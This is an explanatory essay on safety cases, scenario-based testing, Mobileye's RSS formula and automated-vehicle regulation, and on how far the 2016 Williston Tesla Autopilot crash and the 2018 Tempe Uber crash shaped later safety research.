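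All three editions of UL 4600 leave out driver assistance. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, so its prompts concern the machine and the people around it. The most important claim in a Level 2 safety case is about the supervising driver, and UL 4600 has no set of prompts for that. A carmaker could still use the method for a Level 2 system, but it would have to work out the hardest part, the argument about the driver, without guidance from the standard.

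### Waymo's published method

Waymo has described how it builds its safety case but has not published the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) is the main account. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is also how ISO defines safety. Waymo divides hazards into three groups: those in the vehicle's architecture, such as a blind spot between sensors; those in its driving behaviour, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and those in running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

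For driving behaviour, the team uses five questions to check that its criteria leave no gaps:

- How severe could the harm be?
- Did the automated car or another road user start the conflict?
- Does the situation call for obeying a rule, avoiding a conflict or avoiding a collision?
- Is the system working normally or in a degraded state?
- Does the criterion judge single events or totals over many miles?

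The Williston crash would count as a high-severity collision that another road user started while the system was working normally. A Waymo team would have to show which of its criteria covers that combination. This requirement is useful because a combination that no criterion covers is easier to notice than a missing item on a list.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software or expands its service. Some concern process, such as whether engineers have analysed every hazard in scope and resolved every serious bug. Others concern predicted performance, including collisions per million miles compared with a human benchmark, compliance with traffic law, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often a car stops where it obstructs traffic.

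At Waymo, the expert responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with limits on total mileage, cities or weather. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, although single events have blocked releases. Waymo's paper describes what the company measures but omits the numerical targets it requires.

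In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme. The auditors reviewed policies and interviewed staff, and found that the programme met an industry guideline and an international standard on assurance cases. The audit is evidence that Waymo follows its method, but not that the method catches every hazard. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after some of them drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Construction zones and school buses are ordinary hazards, so the reviews before release should have dealt with them. Suspending the freeway trips was consistent with Waymo's criterion on field monitoring.

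### The problem of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, has long criticised safety cases. She argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She proposes that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed all along that the aircraft was "safe anyway", and so missed the hazard that destroyed it. A 2016 safety case for Autopilot could have gone wrong in a similar way, by citing the owner's manual as evidence that drivers would pay attention.

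Waymo accepts that safety cases tend towards this bias, citing Leveson. It responds mainly by separating roles. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the methods write the case, the owners of each method check that the description is accurate, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo also argues that publishing the method in advance makes it harder to select only favourable evidence afterwards.

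*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes building the safety argument alongside the vehicle, while the design can still be changed to fix gaps in the argument. Writers on safety cases also recommend listing "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and answering each one. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites several attempts to generate defeaters with language models.

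These measures help, but in Waymo's version everyone who judges the argument in detail works for the company, and the audit covered only the process. Crash reports are a better safeguard because companies, including Waymo, must file them even when they contradict the safety case.

### PEGASUS and scenario-based testing

The evidence in a safety case often comes from tests of chosen scenarios, because road testing alone would take billions of miles. The German project PEGASUS did much to organise this approach. The government-funded project ran from January 2016 to mid-2019 and brought carmakers, suppliers and researchers together to work out how to approve a Level 3 system for motorways. It began four months before the Williston crash, so the crash cannot have prompted it.

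PEGASUS and related German research describe a scenario at three levels of detail:

1. A functional scenario is a description in words: a truck crosses the road ahead of the car.
2. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range: the car travels at 45 to 80 mph, the truck at 5 to 20 mph, and the truck starts 200 to 800 feet away.
3. A concrete scenario fixes every value: 74 mph, 15 mph and 355 feet.

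Engineers take the range of values for each quantity from recorded traffic and crash data, run many concrete scenarios in simulation, and repeat a selection on test tracks and roads. Testing ten values for each of the three quantities requires 1,000 runs, and the number would rise to 10 billion with ten quantities. Engineers therefore test a sample, concentrating on values that are common or dangerous.

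The project covered motorways, which have no crossing traffic, so its scenario catalogue can properly leave out the crossing truck, but only if drivers cannot switch the system on elsewhere. Of its two German successor projects, SET Level developed simulation methods, and VVM dealt with Levels 4 and 5 in cities, using urban junctions as its main example. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard, sets out a scenario-based process for automated driving on limited-access highways.

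A test also needs a pass mark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes Waymo's tests of conflicts that other road users start and that call for urgent evasive action. The benchmark is a computer model of a sober driver who is always watching the conflict. In 2022 Waymo reported simulations of 16 real fatal crashes in which its car took the place of the vehicle that had to respond. The model driver avoided 10 of the collisions (62.5 per cent) and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75 per cent), too small a difference to show which is better. The attentive driver is still a more demanding standard than the average one, and it matches the question the NTSB asked about the Williston crash.

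*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains how safety assessment results reach a regulator in countries that approve vehicles before sale. The manufacturer assembles the results into a safety case and decides whether the system is ready. The approval authority then decides whether the system meets the legal requirements.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

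In 2017 Mobileye, whose chip processed the camera images in Brown's car, proposed a mathematical approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua calculated that showing a thousandfold improvement on human drivers by road testing alone would take about 30 billion miles. They suggested instead writing the rules of careful driving as formulas and proving that a car that obeys them never causes a crash.

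There are five rules. A car must not hit the vehicle ahead, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as something other drivers give and not something it can take, must be cautious where its view is blocked, and must avoid a crash that others cause if it can do so without causing another. The first rule requires a minimum following distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

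Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a response time of 1 second, a of 2 m/s², b_min of 5 m/s² and b_max of 8 m/s². The four terms are 30, 1, 102.4 and 56.25 metres, so:

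d = 30 + 1 + 102.4 − 56.25 ≈ 77 metres

That is a gap of 2.6 seconds. With a response time of half a second, the gap would be 55 metres. The proof therefore holds only for the chosen values, and a car programmed to assume that the vehicle ahead will brake gently can follow closely and still satisfy the formula.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the distance the car at Williston needed. If the trailer is treated as a stationary object, v_f is zero, and a car at 74 mph needs 157 metres, or 516 feet. If the truck started from rest, the car was probably about 730 feet away when the turn began. A car that followed the rules and had detected the truck could have stopped.

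But the formula takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. If the sensors do not report a trailer, the car has no minimum distance to keep from it and can hit it without breaking any rule it is able to check. This kind of failure occurred at Williston, where the log shows no sign that the car detected the truck. RSS also guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. At Williston the truck driver failed to yield, so the guarantee would have held even though Brown died. Only the fifth rule, on avoiding crashes that others cause, would have been relevant.

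For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using independent sensing systems, so that one is likely to catch what another misses. If each of two systems missed a critical object once in 10,000 hours and the misses were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Real systems can fail together, for example when engineers train them on similar data. The miss rate also depends on how the car combines its sensors. If two sensors each independently miss one object in ten, a car that brakes when either detects something misses 1 per cent of objects, while a car that waits for both to agree misses 19 per cent. Tesla's automatic emergency braking in 2016 required its camera and radar to agree.

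### NHTSA's 2016 policy

On 20 September 2016, NHTSA published its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The Department of Transportation had promised guidance in January, before the crash. The policy invited companies to send the agency a "safety assessment" letter before testing or selling a vehicle at Levels 3 to 5. Companies would explain in it how they had dealt with 15 topics, including the operational design domain, detecting and responding to objects, falling back to a safe state, validation, data recording and the design of controls for people.

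The letter resembled the table of contents of a safety case, but companies did not have to link their claims to evidence or send the letter at all. NHTSA also discussed whether Congress should let it approve vehicles before sale, a power it has never had. A year later, a new version of the policy cut the list to 12 topics by dropping privacy, ethics, and registration and certification.

After the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit these assessments and set up a process for judging whether they were adequate. In 2021 the board told NHTSA that submission was still not mandatory and that the agency still had no such process. By February of that year it had rated NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

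### United Nations rules

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs a forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. Countries that apply its UN Regulations require an authority's approval before a model goes on sale, and they accept one another's approvals. The United States does not take part in this approval system, so none of these regulations governed the cars in the Florida crashes.

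UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h on roads that have a physical divider and ban pedestrians and cyclists. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

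The regulation includes a formula of its own for a slower vehicle that cuts in. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is longer than:

v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is the rate of firm braking in m/s², and 0.35 seconds is the system's reaction time. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the car must cope with any cut-in that leaves more than 1.18 seconds, which an inspector can test on a track.

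UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 driver control assistance systems. It comes closest to what the NTSB asked for after Williston. The car must monitor whether the driver is watching the road and has their hands on the wheel, and must warn a driver who looks away for about five seconds. The maker must state the system's limits, show how the car detects that it has reached them, and describe the system to buyers without misleading them.

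Such a warning might have made a large difference to Brown if he was looking away for long. It would probably have come too late for Banner. If he looked away when the car last detected his hands, the warning would have sounded 2.7 seconds before impact, and he needed about 3.8 seconds to stop.

In June 2026, UNECE's forum adopted rules for automated driving systems as a whole. The requirements centre on the safety case. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), a manufacturer must have audited safety processes, carry out credible tests, provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor it in service and store driving data. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, the drafts relied more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

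The two legal texts are UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States where makers certify their own vehicles. Having two texts may explain why sources disagree about the start date. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the usual wait of about six months before a UN Regulation takes effect.

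### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than matching the average driver.

The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for driving offences that occur while the system is in control. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

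A car that needs supervision cannot qualify, so the driver would remain responsible when using a system like Autopilot. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with trials of commercial services before then.

### The United States in late 2026

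No US federal rule yet requires a company to submit a safety case or get approval before it puts a self-driving car on the road. NHTSA is taking a different approach from the UN. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the agency would seek comment on "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and on tests to measure them, Claims Journal reported. He wants manufacturers to know for certain whether a vehicle complies, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends.

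US law requires federal safety standards to use objective tests, which are easier to enforce than a written argument such as a safety case. But a company can prepare for a known test, and the test may omit the most important hazards, as early tests of automatic braking omitted crossing trucks. A safety case can cover any hazard, but it depends on the judgement of whoever reviews it.

The United States nevertheless supported the UN's Global Technical Regulation, according to Xinhua. Under the agreement behind it, a country that votes for a regulation must start its own process to consider the rule but need not adopt it.

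The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers of automated driving systems to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks, head of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, objected that the draft did not require companies to submit safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. Brooks (2026) added in written testimony that vehicles could go into commercial service without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. His objection is serious because a safety case that nobody outside the company reads offers little protection against confirmation bias, though access on request would still help investigators after a crash.

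Meanwhile, NHTSA is removing rules written for human drivers. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, a taxi without the usual controls. Until such changes take effect, companies need an exemption for vehicles that do not meet the existing standards. Amazon's Zoox got one in the summer of 2026. In September, Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting Cybercabs on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process.

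The planned competency tests and the bill both concern automated driving systems. A Level 2 car can go on sale in the United States without a safety case or any federal test of how well it keeps its driver attentive.

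## How much of the research shift the crash explains

Most of the work on perception software, design hazards and safety cases appeared after the Williston crash, but this does not show that the crash caused it. Research on automated cars was already growing quickly, and authors often open a paper with a famous accident that did not influence their choice of topic.

### What would count as evidence

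The public learned of the Tesla crash on 30 June 2016, so research finished by then cannot be a response to it. A second fatal crash, involving an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, happened on 18 March 2018. The Tesla crash may have prompted research that began between those dates, but the effects of the two crashes are hard to separate in research that began later.

The case that the crash influenced a study is stronger if a funder or an author names it as a reason for the work, though a study can easily cite the crash without being influenced by it. The case is stronger still if the crash also shaped the study's question or method. The hardest test is to ask what researchers would probably have done if Joshua Brown had not died.

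### Work under way before the crash became public

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, set out much of the later agenda a month before the crash. The journal published the paper on 5 April, and Koopman presented it at SAE's annual congress in Detroit on 14 April. He and Wagner argued that testing a vehicle, fixing whatever fails and testing it again would not make autonomous vehicles safe in large numbers. They started from the development process in ISO 26262, which pairs each kind of test with a requirement or design document, and identified five areas where that process runs into trouble:

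- **No driver to fall back on.** Engineers can no longer count on a human to correct a fault.
- **Complex requirements.** It is very hard to write down everything a car must do in traffic.
- **Algorithms that vary from run to run.** A car that passes a test once may fail the same test the next time.
- **Learning from examples.** A trained network has no written rules to compare with a specification.
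- **Operating after a failure.** If nobody can take over, the car must keep driving safely until it can stop.

They also suggested three remedies. A company could release its cars only in easy conditions at first and relax the limits in stages. It could pair the complex driving software with a simpler safety function that monitors it. It could also inject faults to find rare failures sooner. The first remedy resembles the road limits that the NTSB asked for after Williston, and the second resembles the lidar check that Bansal and colleagues built in 2022.

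Koopman and Wagner's paper anticipated the human side of the crash less well. It dealt with vehicles that have no driver to rely on, whereas Brown was supposed to be watching while his car drove. Research on the problem of people monitoring automation goes back further, to Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

Others were studying the problem at the same time as Koopman and Wagner. On 23 April, Koopman (2016) wrote in the mailing-list discussion *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that he and Wagner had finished their paper before RAND published its mileage study. He added that several people had been thinking about the subject "for quite a while" and that their results were only then coming out. In the same discussion, the engineer Mike Ellims doubted that anyone could formally prove that a system had learned the right response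 to every circumstance. Germany's PEGASUS project had begun in January, the month the US Department of Transportation promised its guidance on automated vehicles.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched a programme called Assured Autonomy in August 2017. In its public announcement, DARPA (2017) gave three reasons for the programme and did not mention any crash. First, a defence advisory board had stressed in 2016 that the military must be able to trust autonomous systems. Second, existing safety standards assumed a human operator and a system that stops learning once it is in use. Third, proving by physical trials that a machine was as safe as a human could take decades.

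*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the slides that programme manager Sandeep Neema prepared for prospective bidders, barely mentions the crash. One slide, headed with the statement that assurance for autonomous systems is hard, links to a New York Times story about the crash as a source but doesn't discuss it, so the link may only credit a picture. The slide's three quoted arguments come from documents that predate the news of the crash: RAND's 2016 mileage study, the advisory board's report of June 2016 and a Pentagon testing strategy of May 2015.

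Neema then argued that engineers can assure a brake that a person operates electronically, but not an automatic one that relies on a camera and a trained neural network to avoid collisions. A similar system failed at Williston, and the crash may have suggested the example. But his sample project was an unmanned ship that would learn to follow the rules for avoiding collisions at sea and to trail another vessel.

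The programme extended the safety case, which DARPA called an assurance case, from the design stage into operation. Researchers would first prove what they could about a learned component and search for its failures in simulation. Monitors on the vehicle would then check whether conditions still resembled those in training, and software would update the safety case as conditions changed. Neema's illustrative target was to cut physical trials from between 10,000 and 100,000 to a thousandth of that by the third phase. In January 2020 DARPA (2020) still gave the original technical reason for the work, that learned systems lack a mathematical framework for guaranteeing correct behaviour.

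### The York programme

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme has a clearer origin. University of York (2017) announced the programme on 9 November 2017, with £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and £2 million of its own. The university credited a review that the foundation had published a year earlier. The announcement mentioned driverless cars alongside hospitals, ships and factories, but did not mention a crash.

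Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) grew out of an expert workshop in London on 3 and 4 March 2016, two months before Brown died. It recommended research on how to certify systems that learn, which became a central concern at York. The review also called it a "myth" that a human operator can take control safely when suddenly asked to, citing the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009.

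The foundation published the review in October 2016, so the authors could have added the Tesla crash. They mention the game Pokémon Go, which came out on 6 July, so they were still editing after the crash became public. Yet their discussion of a driver who cannot take over in time doesn't mention Tesla. For these authors at least, the older accidents were enough to make the case.

The York programme ran from 2018 to 2023 and funded 26 demonstration projects, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The programme is now the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* also traces the partnership to the review's recommendations.

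### What the dates show

| Work | Date | Did its authors name the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Bergenhem and colleagues on incomplete safety requirements | 2015 | Too early |
| PEGASUS | January 2016 | Too early |
| Koopman and Wagner; Kalra and Paddock | April 2016 | Too early |
| Lloyd’s Register Foundation review | Workshop in March 2016, published in October | No |
| DeepXplore and DeepTest | May and August 2017 | Yes, as a reason for the work |
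| Assured Autonomy | August 2017 | Only as a link on a slide |
| York programme | November 2017 | Not in the announcement |
| ISO's first text on the safety of the intended functionality | January 2019 | No |

The two papers that mention the crash most clearly are about testing neural networks. Even so, the crash had little influence on their methods. Both teams adapted techniques from ordinary software testing, and neither tested braking.

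Koopman and Wagner's follow-up, *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman, 2018), supports the same conclusion. Its abstract, posted in April 2018, bases the argument on the cost of road testing and the limits of simulation, not on an accident.

### Why counting papers does not settle it

Bibliometric studies count publications by searching a database for phrases in titles, abstracts and keywords. An annual count could show when research on automated vehicles grew, but it would give little evidence of why. A paper takes months to write and review, so responses to a crash announced in mid-2016 would appear mainly in 2017 and 2018, when investment was also rising. In 2018 they would overlap with the first responses to the Tempe crash.

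The number of papers found also depends on the search terms. A search for "autonomous vehicle" returns papers on drones and submarines, but it can miss studies of Autopilot, which researchers more often call partial automation or driver assistance. A fairer test would compare papers on the safety of automated cars with papers on the safety of other systems that use machine learning, such as drones. If both rose at the same rate after 2016, the crash would explain little of the growth.

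Reference lists give some evidence of what researchers built on. *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?* (2019), a study of test tracks, cites papers on testing automated vehicles from September 2015, April 2016, June 2016 and November 2016, and only the last is clearly later than the news of the crash. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still cites both Koopman and Wagner's paper and the RAND study. Two reference lists are too few to show what a whole field was doing, but they fit the other evidence that the research agenda was in place by spring 2016.

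### Deep learning and investment

The rise of deep learning explains the work on neural networks better than the crash does. AlexNet's victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many engineers to use learned networks for vision. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make such a network misclassify a picture. Proofs of local robustness address that weakness, which is unrelated to the crash. The Reluplex team proved its first results on software for unmanned aircraft, which would have needed checking even if the crash had not happened.

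Investment gave companies a reason to care about the results of safety research, because every company that planned to remove the driver needed to show that its vehicle was safe. General Motors agreed to buy the self-driving start-up Cruise in March 2016, before the crash, and Intel agreed to buy Mobileye a year later for about $15 billion. By mid-2017 more than 46 companies were developing AI software to guide autonomous vehicles, according to a Gartner count in C4ISRNET's *DARPA wants self piloted vehicles to drive smarter* (2017). Governments were spending too. The Lloyd's review counted €700 million for robotics under the European Union's research programme and more than £200 million from the British government.

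### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. *Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024) summarises early NTSB findings that the sensors detected her about six seconds before impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not register the need for hard braking until 1.3 seconds before impact, and Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. The operator employed to supervise the car was watching a video on a phone. In November 2019 the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, which resulted from an inadequate safety culture; Herzberg's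 crossing outside a crosswalk; and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The car could have stopped in time if it had braked firmly when it first detected Herzberg. It was travelling at about 43 mph, and braking at 0.7 g from that speed takes about 90 feet. It covered roughly 380 feet between first detecting her and hitting her. Even if it had braked that hard 1.3 seconds before impact, it would have slowed to about 11 mph by the time it reached her.

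Tempe probably did more than Williston to direct attention to how companies test driverless cars. The NTSB concluded that the safety reports companies voluntarily sent to NHTSA had very limited value. It urged Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system, a recommendation it closed in April 2024. It also asked Arizona to require companies to submit a risk management plan, and to have experts review it, before allowing them to test. UL 4600, which followed in 2020, has more in common with Tempe than with Brown's crash, since the standard and the Tempe crash both concern vehicles designed to drive without human supervision. But Tempe cannot explain DeepXplore, Reluplex, Assured Autonomy or the founding of the York programme, all of which came before it.

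### If Brown had not died

Without the 2016 crash, another fatal crash would probably have drawn attention to Autopilot soon afterwards. Tesla owners had driven 130 million miles with it in under nine months. At Tesla's own rate of one death over that distance, there was a 63 per cent chance of at least one more death in the next nine months, even if the fleet had not grown. The true rate was very uncertain, but Gao Yaning had already died in a Tesla crash in China, and the Mountain View crash followed in March 2018.

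The Williston crash changed the public debate more than it changed the research. Without it, Koopman and Wagner's paper, the RAND study and PEGASUS would have been the same, and the York programme would almost certainly have gone ahead. The tools for testing neural networks would probably have appeared at about the same time, with a different opening example. The work that most clearly depended on the crash was about Autopilot itself. Banks, Plant and Stanton's account of "designer error" was based on Brown's drive, and the NTSB's 2017 recommendations came from its investigation of the crash.

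### Stilgoe on who learned from the crash

The sociologist Jack Stilgoe made the crash his main case in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018). Companies describe self-driving cars as machines that learn, and Stilgoe asked who else is learning, what they learn and how. He argued that society has to learn about the technology while the technology learns about roads and people, and that regulators cannot leave society's learning to the companies' algorithms.

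The record mostly supports him. Tesla learned quickly from its own fleet, but outsiders could not check what it had learned, and the data behind NHTSA's 40 per cent claim came out only after a lawsuit. NHTSA learned more slowly, and Jeremy Banner died in a similar crash in 2019.

Computer scientists' use of the crash complicates his argument. NHTSA published its explanation of the camera's limits in January 2017, yet the DeepXplore and DeepTest papers still repeated Tesla's first account later that year. Better access to information would not have been enough, because part of the failure to learn came from people who read only the news stories.

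### Elish on who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, and so protect the technology's reputation, even when the operator had little control over the system. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She circulated the idea in spring 2016 and published it as *Moral Crumple Zones* in 2019. Her early cases were Three Mile Island and the Air France crash, which the Lloyd's report also cited.

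In the Williston crash, her idea fits NHTSA's decision, which stressed the driver's duty to pay attention, better than the NTSB's finding, which also named Autopilot's design. The blame on the two drivers was partly justified, because the truck driver had a duty to yield and Brown could have braked at any time. But Brown could not easily control how the design affected his attention over many months.

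The Uber crash in Tempe is a closer match. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had a basis because the operator had been watching a video, but Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and assigned one person to watch for the car's mistakes.

Blame for Autopilot crashes has since shifted towards Tesla, in NHTSA's second investigation and in the 2025 Benavides verdict. Elish's account describes the first response to these crashes well, but it is less useful for predicting what happens once investigators have hundreds of similar cases and a court has seen the company's records.

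### How later papers use the crash

Some researchers use the crash as evidence for a design choice. Bansal and colleagues built their lidar check in response to four fatal crashes in which the automation had failed to act on an obstacle. Their choice depended on that pattern. If the cars had detected every obstacle but steered badly, for instance, they would have needed a different tool.

Shoker and colleagues also used investigated crashes to justify a design, but the Williston crash supports their argument less well. They argue that driving software often spends too long trying to identify an object exactly, and propose that it give a rougher answer when time is short. The Tempe crash fits this argument, since almost five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to brake. But a faster, rougher answer helps only if the sensors have registered something, and the log from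 Brown's car contains no sign that they did. Shoker and colleagues also date the Mountain View crash to 2017, a year too early.

*Tesla's Autopilot* (Jatavallabha, 2024), an ethics case study, repeats Tesla's argument almost unchanged. Jatavallabha calls one death in 130 million miles "a remarkable contrast" to the national figure, without discussing chance or road type. He attributes the car's failure to the white trailer and bright sky, and lists lidar among Autopilot's sensors, though Brown's car had none. His proposals are more useful and include limiting Autopilot to suitable roads and monitoring drivers better, as the NTSB had recommended seven years earlier.

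In the weakest cases, the crash is only an example, and another well-known accident would have served as well. Ramakrishna's research slides, *Designing Safe Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, list the Tesla and Uber crashes under the heading "Problem of Safety" and then turn to a small model car that steers itself by camera.

A crash is much more useful to researchers if someone has investigated it. Bansal and colleagues left other deaths out of their comparison because no investigation report was available, although those crashes seemed to follow the same pattern. Researchers still study the Williston crash partly because the NTSB published the car's speed, the driver's hand contacts and the limits of the sensors in detail. Engineers have much less to work with from the Handan crash, which has no comparable report.
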